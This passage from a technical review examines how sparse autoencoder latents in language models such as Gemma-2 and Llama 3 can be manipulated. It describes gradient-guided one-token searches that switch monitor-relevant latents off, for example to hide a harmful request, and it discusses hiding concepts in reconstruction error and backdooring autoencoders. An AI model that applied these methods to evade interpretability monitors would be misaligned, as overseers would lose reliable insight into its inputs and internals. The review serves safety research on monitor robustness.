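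Paraphrase is an imperfect test of robustness, because some latents legitimately track a particular word or grammatical form and should switch off when it disappears. Adding information raises a similar difficulty. Bolik and colleagues placed one to five adjectives before a noun and compared the latents active on the noun itself. They expected the original latents to remain, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, but typically 20 to 60 per cent of them switched off, with larger losses when there were more adjectives. TopK autoencoders can't meet this expectation, because they limit how many latents can be active, and once that limit is reached a new latent must replace an old one. Li and colleagues saw a loss of about 30 per cent of overlap after swapping just one word for a synonym. An attack is impressive only to the extent that it has a larger effect than ordinary edits like these.

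### The attacker's options

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, is allowed to change and wants to achieve. For latents, it should also specify what must stay the same.

Li and colleagues' attacker computes gradients through both the network and the encoder, so it needs the weights of both. That is realistic for open models with public dictionaries, but less so for a company's private monitor, where an attacker might know the model but not the autoencoder. Training a substitute autoencoder may not help much with a particular latent, because it may not learn the same one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random initialisations shared only about 30 per cent of their latents.

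The permitted change might be one token, a suffix of 20 tokens, synonyms only, or any text. A user trying to hide a harmful request has no reason to stop at one token, so a tight limit tests fragility rather than representing a likely attacker. An attacker who supplies the autoencoder could also tamper with its weights. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that this can alter a model's behaviour without changing the latent values for any given activation.

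An attacker can try to change the latents in any way or move them towards a chosen code, and can target the whole set or a single latent. Switching a latent off hides a concept from a monitor, and switching it on raises a false alarm. Enough false alarms could make the monitor useless.

Papers often summarise what stayed the same as "the output is unchanged", which can mean several things.

| Held fixed | How to check it | What can still differ |
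|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Compare the texts that the model writes | The probabilities of tokens it did not choose |
| Output distribution | Compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens | Internal activations, and hence later text |
| A probe's verdict | Run a linear classifier on the activations | Everything the classifier ignores |
| Human-judged meaning | Ask people whether the two inputs mean the same | How the model processes them |

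For example, suppose a model gives the next word "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.30, and an attack changes these to 0.45 and 0.40. The model still outputs "Paris" if it always picks the most likely word, but if it samples, it now outputs "Paris" less than half the time. Comparing output tokens would miss this shift, but comparing probability distributions would detect it.

Latents can be correct even when they differ between two inputs that produce identical output. For example, a model may refuse a request for stalking advice and a request for a bomb recipe in the same words. The latents should still differ, because the requests mean different things and the network represents them differently.

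Li and colleagues' optimisation problems place no constraint on the model's output. After the attacks, the researchers tested the activations with linear probes, each trained to detect one broad property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful. The probes missed the property only slightly more often than before. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks did not substantially alter the model's internal representations, but the probes are weak evidence for that. A probe computes one weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the activation can move any distance at right angles to the probe's weights without changing the probe's output. A probe might still classify "Federated defenses" as business news even if the network no longer represents sales.

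The right constraint on an attack depends on the claim it is meant to support. To show that someone can evade a monitor, an attack has to preserve the harmful answer, but it can change the wording of the prompt freely. To show that a latent's label is unreliable, a study needs evidence that the labelled property is still present in the input, and preferably in the network's activations as well.

### Changing tokens and changing embeddings

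A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding. An attacker can change the tokens or change the embeddings directly. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) defines a discrete attack, which appends m tokens from the vocabulary, and a continuous attack, which adds a vector δ_i of length at most ε to each token's embedding.

The discrete search is hard because there are too many combinations to test them all. For a prompt of 15 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about two million ways to replace or append one token, and about two trillion ways to make two such changes. Attacks such as Li and colleagues' therefore use gradients to shortlist promising tokens and then run the model on a sample of them.

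The continuous search can follow the gradient directly. At each step, the attacker moves the embeddings slightly in the direction that most improves the objective and shrinks any δ_i longer than ε. In Llama 3 8B, a 15-token prompt gives the attacker 15 × 4,096, or 61,440, numbers to adjust at once, and many tiny changes can add up, as they do with the pixels of an image. The resulting vectors almost never match the embeddings of real tokens, so a user could not produce them by typing text. Only someone who runs the model and can insert vectors into it could carry out the attack.

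If ε is large enough for the continuous attacker to reach every embedding that a token attacker may use, the damage from the worst continuous change is an upper bound on the damage from replacing tokens, though the true figure may be far lower. With a small ε, this bound is no longer guaranteed. If the nearest other token lies at a distance of 1 and ε is 0.1, the only real text within reach is the original, and a token attacker might do more damage by making a larger jump. A failed search for a damaging change doesn't establish a bound either, since a better search might succeed.

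No published study appears to have run token attacks and embedding attacks on the same latents, so the size of the gap is unknown. The closest work on continuous changes concerns images, where any small change to the pixels still produces a real input. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an earlier paper by Stevinson and colleagues, compares latents on 10,000 pairs of original and attacked images. Those attacks aimed to change the vision model's answer, and the latents changed as a side effect, so the comparison doesn't show whether someone can manipulate the latents alone.

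### What standard benchmarks measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. Some of its eight metrics measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations, whether a language model can explain its latents, and whether a few latents suffice to detect a known concept. Several others measure how editing the latents affects a classifier or the model. None searches for inputs that produce misleading latent activations. The closest is the metric for feature absorption, in which a latent for, say, words starting with S fails to activate on some of them because a more specific latent activates instead. That metric checks for such failures only on ordinary words.

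In 2026, Chanin tested whether six SAEBench metrics give the same score when repeated, improve as an autoencoder trains, distinguish one autoencoder from another, and track the ground truth on synthetic data with known features. Chanin did not test how the metrics respond to altered inputs, so a metric could pass these tests without measuring robustness.

Two metrics failed badly. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for gender are set to zero. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on this metric than 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation sets the latents for one class to zero and measures whether classifiers for other classes lose accuracy. With 50 or more latents set to zero, scores fell as training progressed, which would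 imply that training made the autoencoders worse. The most reliable metric trains classifiers on a few latents across 113 datasets, but even its scores made it hard to tell variants of one design apart.

These results weaken an argument in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026), which studies how pruning a model, or setting many of its weights to zero, affects an existing autoencoder. The paper argues that four groups of SAEBench metrics are jointly sufficient to detect any resulting failure, but two of the four are the metrics that Chanin advises against using.

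In their theory, Gupte and colleagues assume that the autoencoder is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the activation changes the reconstruction by at most a proportionate amount. This holds for ReLU but not for JumpReLU, which jumps at each latent's threshold, but the dictionaries in their main experiments use JumpReLU. Pruning also shifts activations without regard to any particular latent, whereas an attacker can target one. Gupte and colleagues note that 5 per cent of latents can behave incorrectly even when the reconstruction score is 0.99.

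## Can changing one token rewrite the latents of a language model?

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. In their experiments, one well-chosen token usually changed most of a text's active latents and could often switch a particular latent on or off. Ordinary edits also change many latents, so these results have to be compared with the effects of edits not chosen by a search. The results also require evidence that the model still represented the text in the same way.

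### Models, texts and readout

Li and colleagues attacked five dictionaries. Four have JumpReLU encoders and come from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. Two of these are for Gemma-2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and two are for Gemma-2 9B, with about 16,000 and 131,000. The fifth is a TopK dictionary for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents. The main experiments used layers past the middle of the network, such as layer 30 of 42 in Gemma-2 9B. The researchers avoided early layers, which mostly represent surface patterns, and the last layers, where concepts are hard to separate.

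The short texts came in pairs (x₁, x₂) from four datasets. Every attack altered x₁, and the goal of targeted attacks was to make the latents of x₁ resemble those of x₂.

| Dataset | Starting text x₁ | Target text x₂ | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful request | Harmless request | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headline | Sports headline | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive film review | Negative film review | 10 to 20 |
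| Art & Science | Art or humanities | Science or technology | 20 to 30 |

For each dictionary and dataset, the researchers chose 200 pairs whose codes overlapped little at the start. They read the latents at the last word of the added phrase, "The previous sentence is about", where the model is about to name the topic. The attacker could replace one token of x₁ or append one to it, but could not change the added phrase. The researchers ran a separate search for each position, so a 15-token text needed 16 searches.

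### How the search works

The search uses gradients to shortlist tokens, but the overlap ratio has no useful gradient. Because the ratio is based on a count of shared latents, it normally stays the same when a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount and jumps when the change is slightly larger. Li and colleagues therefore used a smooth loss to propose tokens and the true overlap ratio to choose among them. They adapted the procedure from greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 method for finding suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests.

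For a targeted attack on the whole set of latents, one round at one position has five steps:

1. Compute the raw values z̃ = W_enc h + b_enc for the current text and for the target, before the encoder sets most of them to zero.
2. Compute the loss −cos(z̃₁′, z̃₂), which falls as the two lists of raw values become more alike.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the token at this position, and list the 300 tokens that it predicts would lower the loss most.
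4. Draw 200 candidates at random from the list, put each one into the text, and run the model and the encoder.
5. Compute the true overlap with the target for each candidate, and keep the best one if it beats the current text.

The search repeats this for 30 rounds. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity to the original text's own raw values instead, and runs for 10 rounds. To raise a single latent t, the search uses the gradient of

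log( exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ),

which grows as latent t gains on the others. It then keeps the candidate that gives latent t the highest rank. To switch a latent off, it reverses both signs. These searches run for 10 rounds of 100 candidates.

The last two steps of the procedure are important because the gradient is only a rough guide. It describes the effect of very small changes to an embedding, but replacing a token makes a large one. The loss also covers every raw value in the dictionary, while the overlap ratio depends only on the highest ones.

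The search tests only a small part of Gemma-2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Thirty rounds of 200 candidates make 6,000 tests, enough to cover about 2 per cent of the vocabulary, but many tests repeat a token. Each round draws its 200 candidates with replacement from a list of 300, which yields about 146 different tokens on average. The list changes only when the text does, because the same text gives the same gradient. A search that improves the text five times therefore uses six lists and tests at most 1,800 different tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the vocabulary. For a single latent, the search runs at most 1,000 tests, enough to cover 0.4 per cent.

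An attacker could test many more candidate tokens. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that an attack with 50 rounds of 600 candidates took about 10 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, testing the entire vocabulary at one position would take less than an hour and a half. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on what changing one token can do.

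### Changing the whole set

The main experiment used harmful requests and the largest Gemma dictionary. A targeted one-token change nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Untargeted changes reduced the overlap with the original from 100 per cent to between 20 and 30 per cent. The other dictionaries and datasets gave similar results.

For example, one prompt was a request for a tutorial on how to commit insider trading. Replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" raised the overlap between its latents and those of a question about analog watches from 28.7 to 57.9 per cent. When "MyBatis", the name of a software library, was appended to a request for a threatening letter, only 20.2 per cent of the original top latents remained.

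An attacker's control seems to depend heavily on the position of the changed token. In the earlier version, Li and colleagues found that appending one token to news headlines raised the overlap with the target by 56 to 65 per cent of its starting value, while replacing one token raised it by only about 25 per cent, averaged over positions. An appended token probably has more influence because it is closest to the point where the latents are read. These figures are not directly comparable with the near doubling in the final version, which used different text pairs.

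Some of the change in a targeted attack may also be correct. The search appended "UAV AMC algorithms" to a sentence about Islamic architecture to make it resemble one about self-driving vehicles, and latents for technology ought to fire on that text. The connection between "Ethereum" and analog watches is much harder to see, so the insider-trading example is better evidence of a misleading code. The overlap ratio does not distinguish these two cases.

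The attacks worked at every depth tested. The earlier version gives the numbers for Art & Science, where the targeted attack appended three tokens and the untargeted attack appended one.

| Model and layer | Overlap with target before attack (%) | Overlap with target after targeted attack (%) | Overlap with original after untargeted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
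| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4 | 51.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1 | 57.9 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7 | 39.1 | 6.3 |

In deeper layers, targeted attacks reach a lower overlap and untargeted attacks do more damage. Li and colleagues suggest this is because later layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which a few tokens can disturb more easily than steer, but they did not test this explanation.

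In every row of the table, an attacked sentence shares fewer top latents with its own original than two unrelated sentences share with each other. At layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, the overlaps are 10.9 and 32.4 per cent respectively. The researchers do not discuss this pattern. The attack seems to displace even the latents that come from the shared final words. A change of topic would not do that, so the appended token more likely puts the model in a state that ordinary sentences rarely produce. One successful token was "setImageBitmap", a programming term, placed after a sentence about philosophical scepticism. A filter for unusual text might catch many of these attacks, although a patient attacker could restrict the search to ordinary words.

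An attacker who lacks the weights of the monitored model might prepare the text on a different one. In the earlier version, untargeted attacks made for Llama 3 8B or Gemma-2 9B lowered the overlap in the other model by 41 to 45 percentage points, about half their effect on the model they were made for. This is a modest result, because swapping in a synonym lowered the overlap in these two models by 31 to 34 points in the final version. Targeted suffixes of three tokens kept more of their effect, raising the overlap with the target by 46 to 49 per cent of its starting value, compared with 69 to 75 per cent in the original model. General disruption would not move the latents towards a chosen text, but words on the target's topic would, in any model that represents their meaning.

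### Switching single latents

A monitor may depend on one latent, such as one for deception, so the whole-set results don't show whether an attacker could evade such a monitor. For each task, Li and colleagues picked five latents and tried to switch them on or off one at a time. In the targeted setting, they chose latents that were highly active on one text of a pair and inactive on the other. In the untargeted setting, they chose the latents with the highest or lowest values on x₁, regardless of x₂.

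Overall, a one-token change could switch more than 60 per cent of the selected latents, and about 90 per cent when the goal was to switch a latent off. Those figures come from the targeted setting. The earlier version, which tested ten latents per task, shows how much the choice of latents matters. Its success rates for Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2 9B on two datasets fell in these ranges:

| Latents tested | Switched on (%) | Switched off (%) |
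|---|---|---|
| Active on one text of the pair but not the other | 56 to 64 | 82 to 95 |
| Lowest or highest values on x₁ | 0 | 23 to 34 |

Li and colleagues think the attempts to activate the lowest latents failed because many of those latents are dead, meaning no input activates them. If so, the zero success rate is little reassurance, since nobody would use a dead latent as a monitor.

The success rate against the highest latents may be low because, as Li and colleagues point out, some latents are almost always active, whatever the text says. It could also be low because the highest latents are farthest above the cutoff, so the activation has to move further to switch them off. The difference matters for monitoring because a latent that is always on carries no information about the text, while one that fires strongly in response to the text might be hard to silence. The published success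 rates do not separate the two explanations.

The targeted switch-off is the more relevant test for someone who wants to hide a harmful request, because its latents respond to the harmful text and not to the harmless one. In one request for instructions on stealing from a store, the search replaced the final word, "caught", with the symbols "%)", and one latent fell from 5th place to 53,728th. In the other direction, replacing "bounce" with "estate" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" raised a latent that was active on a baseball headline from 9,715th place to 9th.

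The researchers chose these latents by their activity rather than their meaning. The 90 per cent success rate therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker could switch off a latent labelled "theft" while the request was still about theft.

A smaller test by Li and colleagues comes closer to this question. They took two latents from Gemma-2 9B dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with their labels and the texts that activate them most strongly. They then attacked those texts, this time measuring each latent at the tokens where it had originally fired and adding no words. One latent fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its top example describes a man who was "stabbed several times" and then hurled a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at the word "hurled".

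"Hurled" still describes the same action in the altered sentence, so this is a clear mismatch between a latent and its apparent meaning. But the latent had also fired on "radio" and "post", so a label about verbs of movement was incomplete before the attack. The other latent, which fires on words such as "was", "has" and "is", gave a similar result. Li and colleagues describe the attacks on Neuronpedia latents as very successful but give no success rate, so these two cases show that well-labelled latents can fail, but not how often.

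### How much would an ordinary edit change?

To measure how much the latents change without a search, Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, to write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the versions kept between 66.2 and 73.4 per cent of the original's top latents, depending on the dictionary. An untargeted attack removes 70 to 80 percentage points, so roughly 30 of those could come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

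The same synonyms switched none of the selected individual latents on or off in any of the five dictionaries. The synonym test used the untargeted selection, so the latents to be switched off were the strongest ones. The adversarial search switched off only 23 to 34 per cent of such latents in the earlier version, which is a fairer comparison than the attacks' 90 per cent success rate. The gap between zero and about 30 per cent supports the claim that flipping a strong latent takes a search. How often a synonym would flip the latents in the targeted setting is unknown.

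Both synonym results make sense if most of the turnover happens near the cutoff. If 60 latents are active and a synonym replaces the weakest 18, the overlap ratio falls to 0.70, but the five strongest latents stay on. Huang and colleagues found that paraphrases switched off almost all the latents nearest the cutoff and almost none of those farthest from it. They also tested how well the margin predicts such losses by pairing active latents that a paraphrase switched off with ones that stayed on. At seven depths of GPT-2, the lost latent had the smaller margin in 73 to 85 per cent of pairs.

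Their dictionaries use TopK, but Bolik and colleagues found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google. When adding an adjective switched off latents on the following noun, they checked the raw values of the lost latents that had also been active in earlier layers. About 80 per cent had raw values close to zero and below the threshold, and only a few were strongly negative.

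A latent can drop out because of feature absorption rather than damage. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a latent for algebra fires in place of one for mathematics. Replacing a word with a slightly more specific synonym could have the same effect. Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of the losses they saw, because dictionaries designed to reduce it lost latents at similar rates.

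No other group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of the one-token attacks. The closest independent evidence comes from *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026), which measured the effects of ordinary edits on a larger scale. Mei and Ma used 1,000 prompts and 27 autoencoders for eight models, and read the latents at the end of a phrase that stayed the same in every version of a prompt.

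| Edit | Example | Active latents switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a minor word | "Maya" becomes "Olivia" | 13 |
| Add punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 19 |
| Put an unrelated sentence first | "The office window was closed before lunch." | 47 |
| Put the prompt in a format wrapper | "Prompt:" at the start | 48 |

The 13 per cent loss for a replaced word is less than half the loss that Li and colleagues found for synonyms. The two studies differ in their models, their edits and where they read the latents, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. In the last two rows, an irrelevant remark or a change of format switched off nearly half of the active latents, although nobody had searched for a harmful change. Li and colleagues' search did considerably more damage with one token, but even ordinary differences between prompts would cause trouble for a monitor that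 compares whole sets of latents.

Much of this turnover follows a pattern. For each type of edit, Mei and Ma selected latents that changed strongly and consistently in one set of altered prompts, then checked them in others. The selected latents changed in the same direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for latents chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changing ones. Some latents may therefore be responding correctly to a prompt's format or context. If so, a large drop in overlap would mean that the model represents the text differently in some respect, even though the main request is the same.

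Mei and Ma also trained linear classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. After each type of edit, the classifiers still ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 90 per cent of the time, and between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of their decisions changed. Each classifier combined several hundred latents, so losing some of them could have only a limited effect. Mei and Ma did not search for prompts that would fool these classifiers.

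A token such as "setImageBitmap" differs from a synonym both because a search selected it and because it is out of place in the sentence. Inserting random tokens would show how much of the damage comes from the strangeness alone, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test. The search could therefore contribute much less than the comparison with synonyms suggests, particularly in untargeted attacks.

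### Did the model still represent the text correctly?

If an inserted token changed the model's own understanding of the text, a change in the latents could accurately reflect that. Li and colleagues tested for this with linear probes on the model's activations. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe to detect one property: a harmful request, business news, positive sentiment, or a topic in art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90 per cent accurate on unaltered texts. They then applied each probe to 600 attacked texts and measured how much more often it missed the property.

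The share of misses rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The largest rise, for sentiment in Gemma-2 2B, was about 27 of the 600 texts. For Gemma-2 9B, no rise exceeded 1.5 points, and for Llama 3 8B, the share did not change for three of the four probes. The probes could almost always still detect the broad property they were trained to find, even though most of the top latents could change.

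This is good evidence that the attacks don't just scramble the activations. It is much weaker evidence about narrower concepts, such as the falling sales in the "Federated" headline.

The test also favors the probes, because the search targeted only the latents. Tokens chosen to lower a probe's score might do so as easily as these tokens changed the latents. The results show that attacks on latents seldom also fool a probe, but they don't establish that probes are harder to attack.

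In the earlier version, Li and colleagues instead had the model complete "The previous sentence is about" before and after an attack, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the two summaries had the same main topic. The topic stayed the same in 94 to 100 per cent of cases after one-token changes, and in 93 or 94 per cent after three-token suffixes. The judge agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 pairs. In one case where the topic changed, the search had appended "differential geometryDegrees" to a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, and Gemma-2 9B summarised the sentence as being about differential geometry. New latents for mathematics would have been accurate there, because the model's output had also shifted to the inserted words.

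Keeping the main topic is a loose requirement, since a summary can omit or change most of the details and still pass. Neither check tested whether a model would still carry out an altered harmful request, so Li and colleagues did not show that a user could evade a monitor and still get a useful answer.

In the earlier abstract, Li and colleagues claim that the attacks work without notably affecting the model's outputs. In the final abstract, they make the stronger claim that the attacks work without notably affecting its activations, which they support mainly with the set of probes. They are also more cautious in the final version about what the results imply for sparse autoencoders. They write that the results are not a verdict against them, and suggest that future methods could filter out the unreliable latents.

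Neither version reports the distance or angle by which the activation h moved, which would help show whether small movements were enough to change the latents. Some of the published examples imply a substantial change. For the latent in the theft request to fall from 5th place to 53,728th, its raw value had to drop a long way or tens of thousands of other latents had to rise past it, and a slight movement around a threshold would not cause either. At least in that example, the inserted token changed the activation in ways that affected the encoder's output, even if a probe for harmful requests might have given the same result.

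## Can a model's behaviour change while its latents stay the same?

Li and colleagues' definition also covers the opposite failure, in which two texts with very different meanings produce nearly the same code. A monitor that reads only latents could not tell such texts apart, even if the model responded to them differently. Whether this can happen depends on how far an activation can move without changing its code, and on whether later layers respond to the movement.

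### The same-code condition

Suppose a changed input moves the activation from h to h + δ. Latent i has encoder weights w_i and bias b_i, so its raw value changes by w_i · δ. The dictionaries that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released in *Gemma Scope* use JumpReLU, with a threshold θ_i for each latent. The two activations therefore have exactly the same code if δ meets two conditions:

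- For every active latent i, w_i · δ = 0.
- For every inactive latent j, w_j · h + b_j + w_j · δ ≤ θ_j.

With TopK, the smallest active value takes the place of θ_j. The decoder rebuilds the same ĥ from both activations, so all of δ ends up in the reconstruction error:

(h + δ) − ĥ = (h − ĥ) + δ.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) reports that an activation in Gemma-2 9B has 3,584 entries. Gemma Scope has dictionaries of 131,072 latents for every layer of this model. If 60 latents are active, the first condition imposes 60 equations, which leave at least 3,524 dimensions in which δ can vary. The other 131,012 latents impose one inequality each. If none of them is exactly at its threshold, the activation can move at least slightly in any of the free dimensions.

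We can infer little from the number of free dimensions about how far the activation can move. There are about 37 inequalities for each free dimension, so the region that satisfies them all could be narrow. For a rough estimate, suppose the encoder's rows have length one and point in random directions, and every inactive latent is the same margin m below its threshold. A movement of length L in a random direction changes a typical latent's raw value by about L/√3,524, or L/59. The largest increase among the 131,012 inactive latents is about 4.4 times that, so the activation can move about 13m before any of them switches on. In the worst direction, it can move only about m. Real encoders are not random, and some inactive latents are very close to their thresholds, so the true distance could be much shorter.

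In the earlier example with three features in two dimensions, how far the activation can move without changing the code depends heavily on the direction. When only feature 2 is present, only latent 2 fires, and δ must be at right angles to v2, as v3 is. Adding 0.65 units of feature 3 leaves the code unchanged, because reading 2 stays at 1, reading 1 falls to 0.08 and reading 3 only just reaches the threshold of 0.65. A feature can therefore be present at well over half strength without affecting the code. Moving more than 0.0625 units the opposite way switches latent 1 on.

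A monitor that checks only one latent allows a much wider range of δ, since keeping that latent off requires satisfying only one inequality. But a user can change only the tokens, so they cannot choose δ freely.

Even a large change δ to the activation won't alter the model's behaviour if later layers don't respond to it. Those layers multiply the activation by their own weights, which aren't taken into account in ordinary autoencoder training, so the directions they use need not match the ones the encoder detects. Because δ ends up in the reconstruction error, experiments on that error are the main evidence about whether later layers use information that the latents miss.

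### Do later layers use the error?

A common test replaces the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, runs the rest of the network and measures how much worse it predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues found that this worsened predictions more in the residual stream than at the output of a single attention or MLP sub-layer, although the dictionaries left a roughly comparable share of the variance unexplained. They suggest this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later layers through the residual stream. Predictions worsened least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on a multilingual dataset, perhaps because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. Saiyed and colleagues found that the same replacement changed how models responded to adversarial prompts.

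Any change of the same size might do as much damage, so these results don't show that the error contains anything important. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) compared the error with other changes of equal length, measuring how far each one shifted the model's next-token probabilities over about two million tokens. Replacing h with ĥ shifted these probabilities much more than moving h in a completely random direction. This confirmed an earlier finding that had made reconstruction errors look pathological.

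A random direction is a poor baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore also moved activations along the difference between two random vectors, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The effect of the reconstruction error was generally close to this baseline, although the match varied by layer. The errors no longer looked unusually harmful, but they still affected the output about as much as ordinary variation in activations does, so a change hidden in the error could also affect it.

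Small changes to the activation may have little effect on the output, though. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, the output typically stayed almost the same until the activation had moved some distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also describes such plateaus around the model's real activations. To change the output without changing the code, δ must be long enough to leave the plateau but keep every inactive latent below its threshold. Lee and Heimersheim did not test whether one movement could do both.

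The autoencoder's training objective also affects what ends up in the error. Lee and Heimersheim tested "end-to-end" autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. Moving an activation along their error directions had little effect up to a distance of about 50, compared with an average distance of 82 between two real activations. With this training, the error seems to contain more of the information that the model doesn't use.

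### What is in the error?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error on about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 of these to predict the error vector from the activation h, and tested it on the rest. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. A separate linear probe explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length. They infer that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces. An activation can probably move furthest in these subspaces without changing its code, because few latents respond to them.

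In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error, which the linear map could not predict, remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. Large and small dictionaries also had their largest errors on the same tokens. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best code reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. If these trends continue, neither larger dictionaries nor better encoders will eliminate the error.

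Engels and colleagues then added each part of the error back to ĥ separately, at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so later layers appear to use both.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) divides the reconstruction error into a part aligned with directions relevant to prediction and a part orthogonal to them. Adding back the aligned part lowered the loss by 0.111. Leaving out the orthogonal part let the network predict better from the reconstruction than from the original activation. The network must therefore respond to the orthogonal part, even though it isn't useful for prediction.

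### Can the error hide a concept that matters?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for harmful intent. They trained linear probes, some on the original activations and others on the reconstructions, using about 4,000 prompts to a chat version of Gemma-2 9B. They then tested the probes on familiar kinds of prompt and on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some of which used unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse).

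The scores measure how often a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probes on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower than the probes on original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probes on original activations misranked at most about one pair in 1,000, so the probes on reconstructions misranked about one in 20. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the gap only to 0.039.

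The dictionary therefore discarded some information about harmful intent, and the loss was much larger on unfamiliar prompts, where a monitor would need the information most. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses, so this test doesn't show that the missing information affects the model's behaviour.

*what is the functional role of sae errors*, a report on an AI Safety Camp project, gives more direct evidence that a model uses SAE errors. After a phrase such as "The girl that the assistants hate", Gemma-2 2B must choose a verb that agrees with "girl", not "assistants". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages over many prompts. This cut performance to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model that receives only average values throughout. Restoring about 25 latents in layers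 18 and 19 raised the score to between 0.8 and 0.9.

The errors in earlier layers therefore seem to carry information that the model needs to compute those later latents. Inserting the errors from a sentence that needs the other verb form pushed the model towards that form, so the errors must have contained something specific to the sentence. This makes it less convincing that the replacement simply put the network in an unusual state in which it could not compute the later latents.

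The researchers first suspected that the model builds up a feature over several layers, and that no single layer's dictionary captures the unfinished version. They also considered the simpler explanation that the dictionaries missed some complete features. In either case, information missing from the latents at one layer can appear in the latents at a later one, so a monitor that reads several layers is harder to evade than one that reads only one.

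These experiments all changed the error directly and kept that layer's latent values fixed, without running the encoder again on the altered activation. Later layers responded to the change, but the encoder might have produced different latent values from the altered activation. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) cites stronger evidence about monitors that read selected latents, from research in which harmful behaviour persisted without triggering them.

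### Why this failure is harder to measure

The size of the reconstruction error is easy to compute and gives a partial warning. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike a model's training data often have larger errors. But moving the activation by half the length of the existing error, at right angles to it, lengthens the error by only about 12 per cent. Ordinary variation between texts could easily hide such an increase.

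A dictionary can also have a small average error without having found most features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders for Gemma-3 1B on how well the effects of individual latents predict the model's behaviour when researchers combine those latents. Across three tasks, unexplained variance had almost no correlation with two measures of prediction failure (−0.11 to 0.03). A smaller reconstruction error therefore does not necessarily make a dictionary a better guide to the model's behaviour.

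It is also difficult to search directly for cases where behaviour changes while the latents don't, because a researcher has to keep up to 131,072 latent values steady while looking for a change in behaviour that could take almost any form. The researcher can't use the latents to guide the search, because they don't reflect the change. By contrast, a researcher can show that a harmless edit changes the latents by comparing two lists of latent values.

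Replacing a token shifts the activation considerably, so two different texts will rarely have exactly the same code. Researchers would need to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a loose limit could lead them to ignore the latents that register the change. Li and colleagues' targeted attacks searched for texts with different meanings and similar codes, but the codes still differed substantially. Their search was limited, so it does not rule out closer matches.

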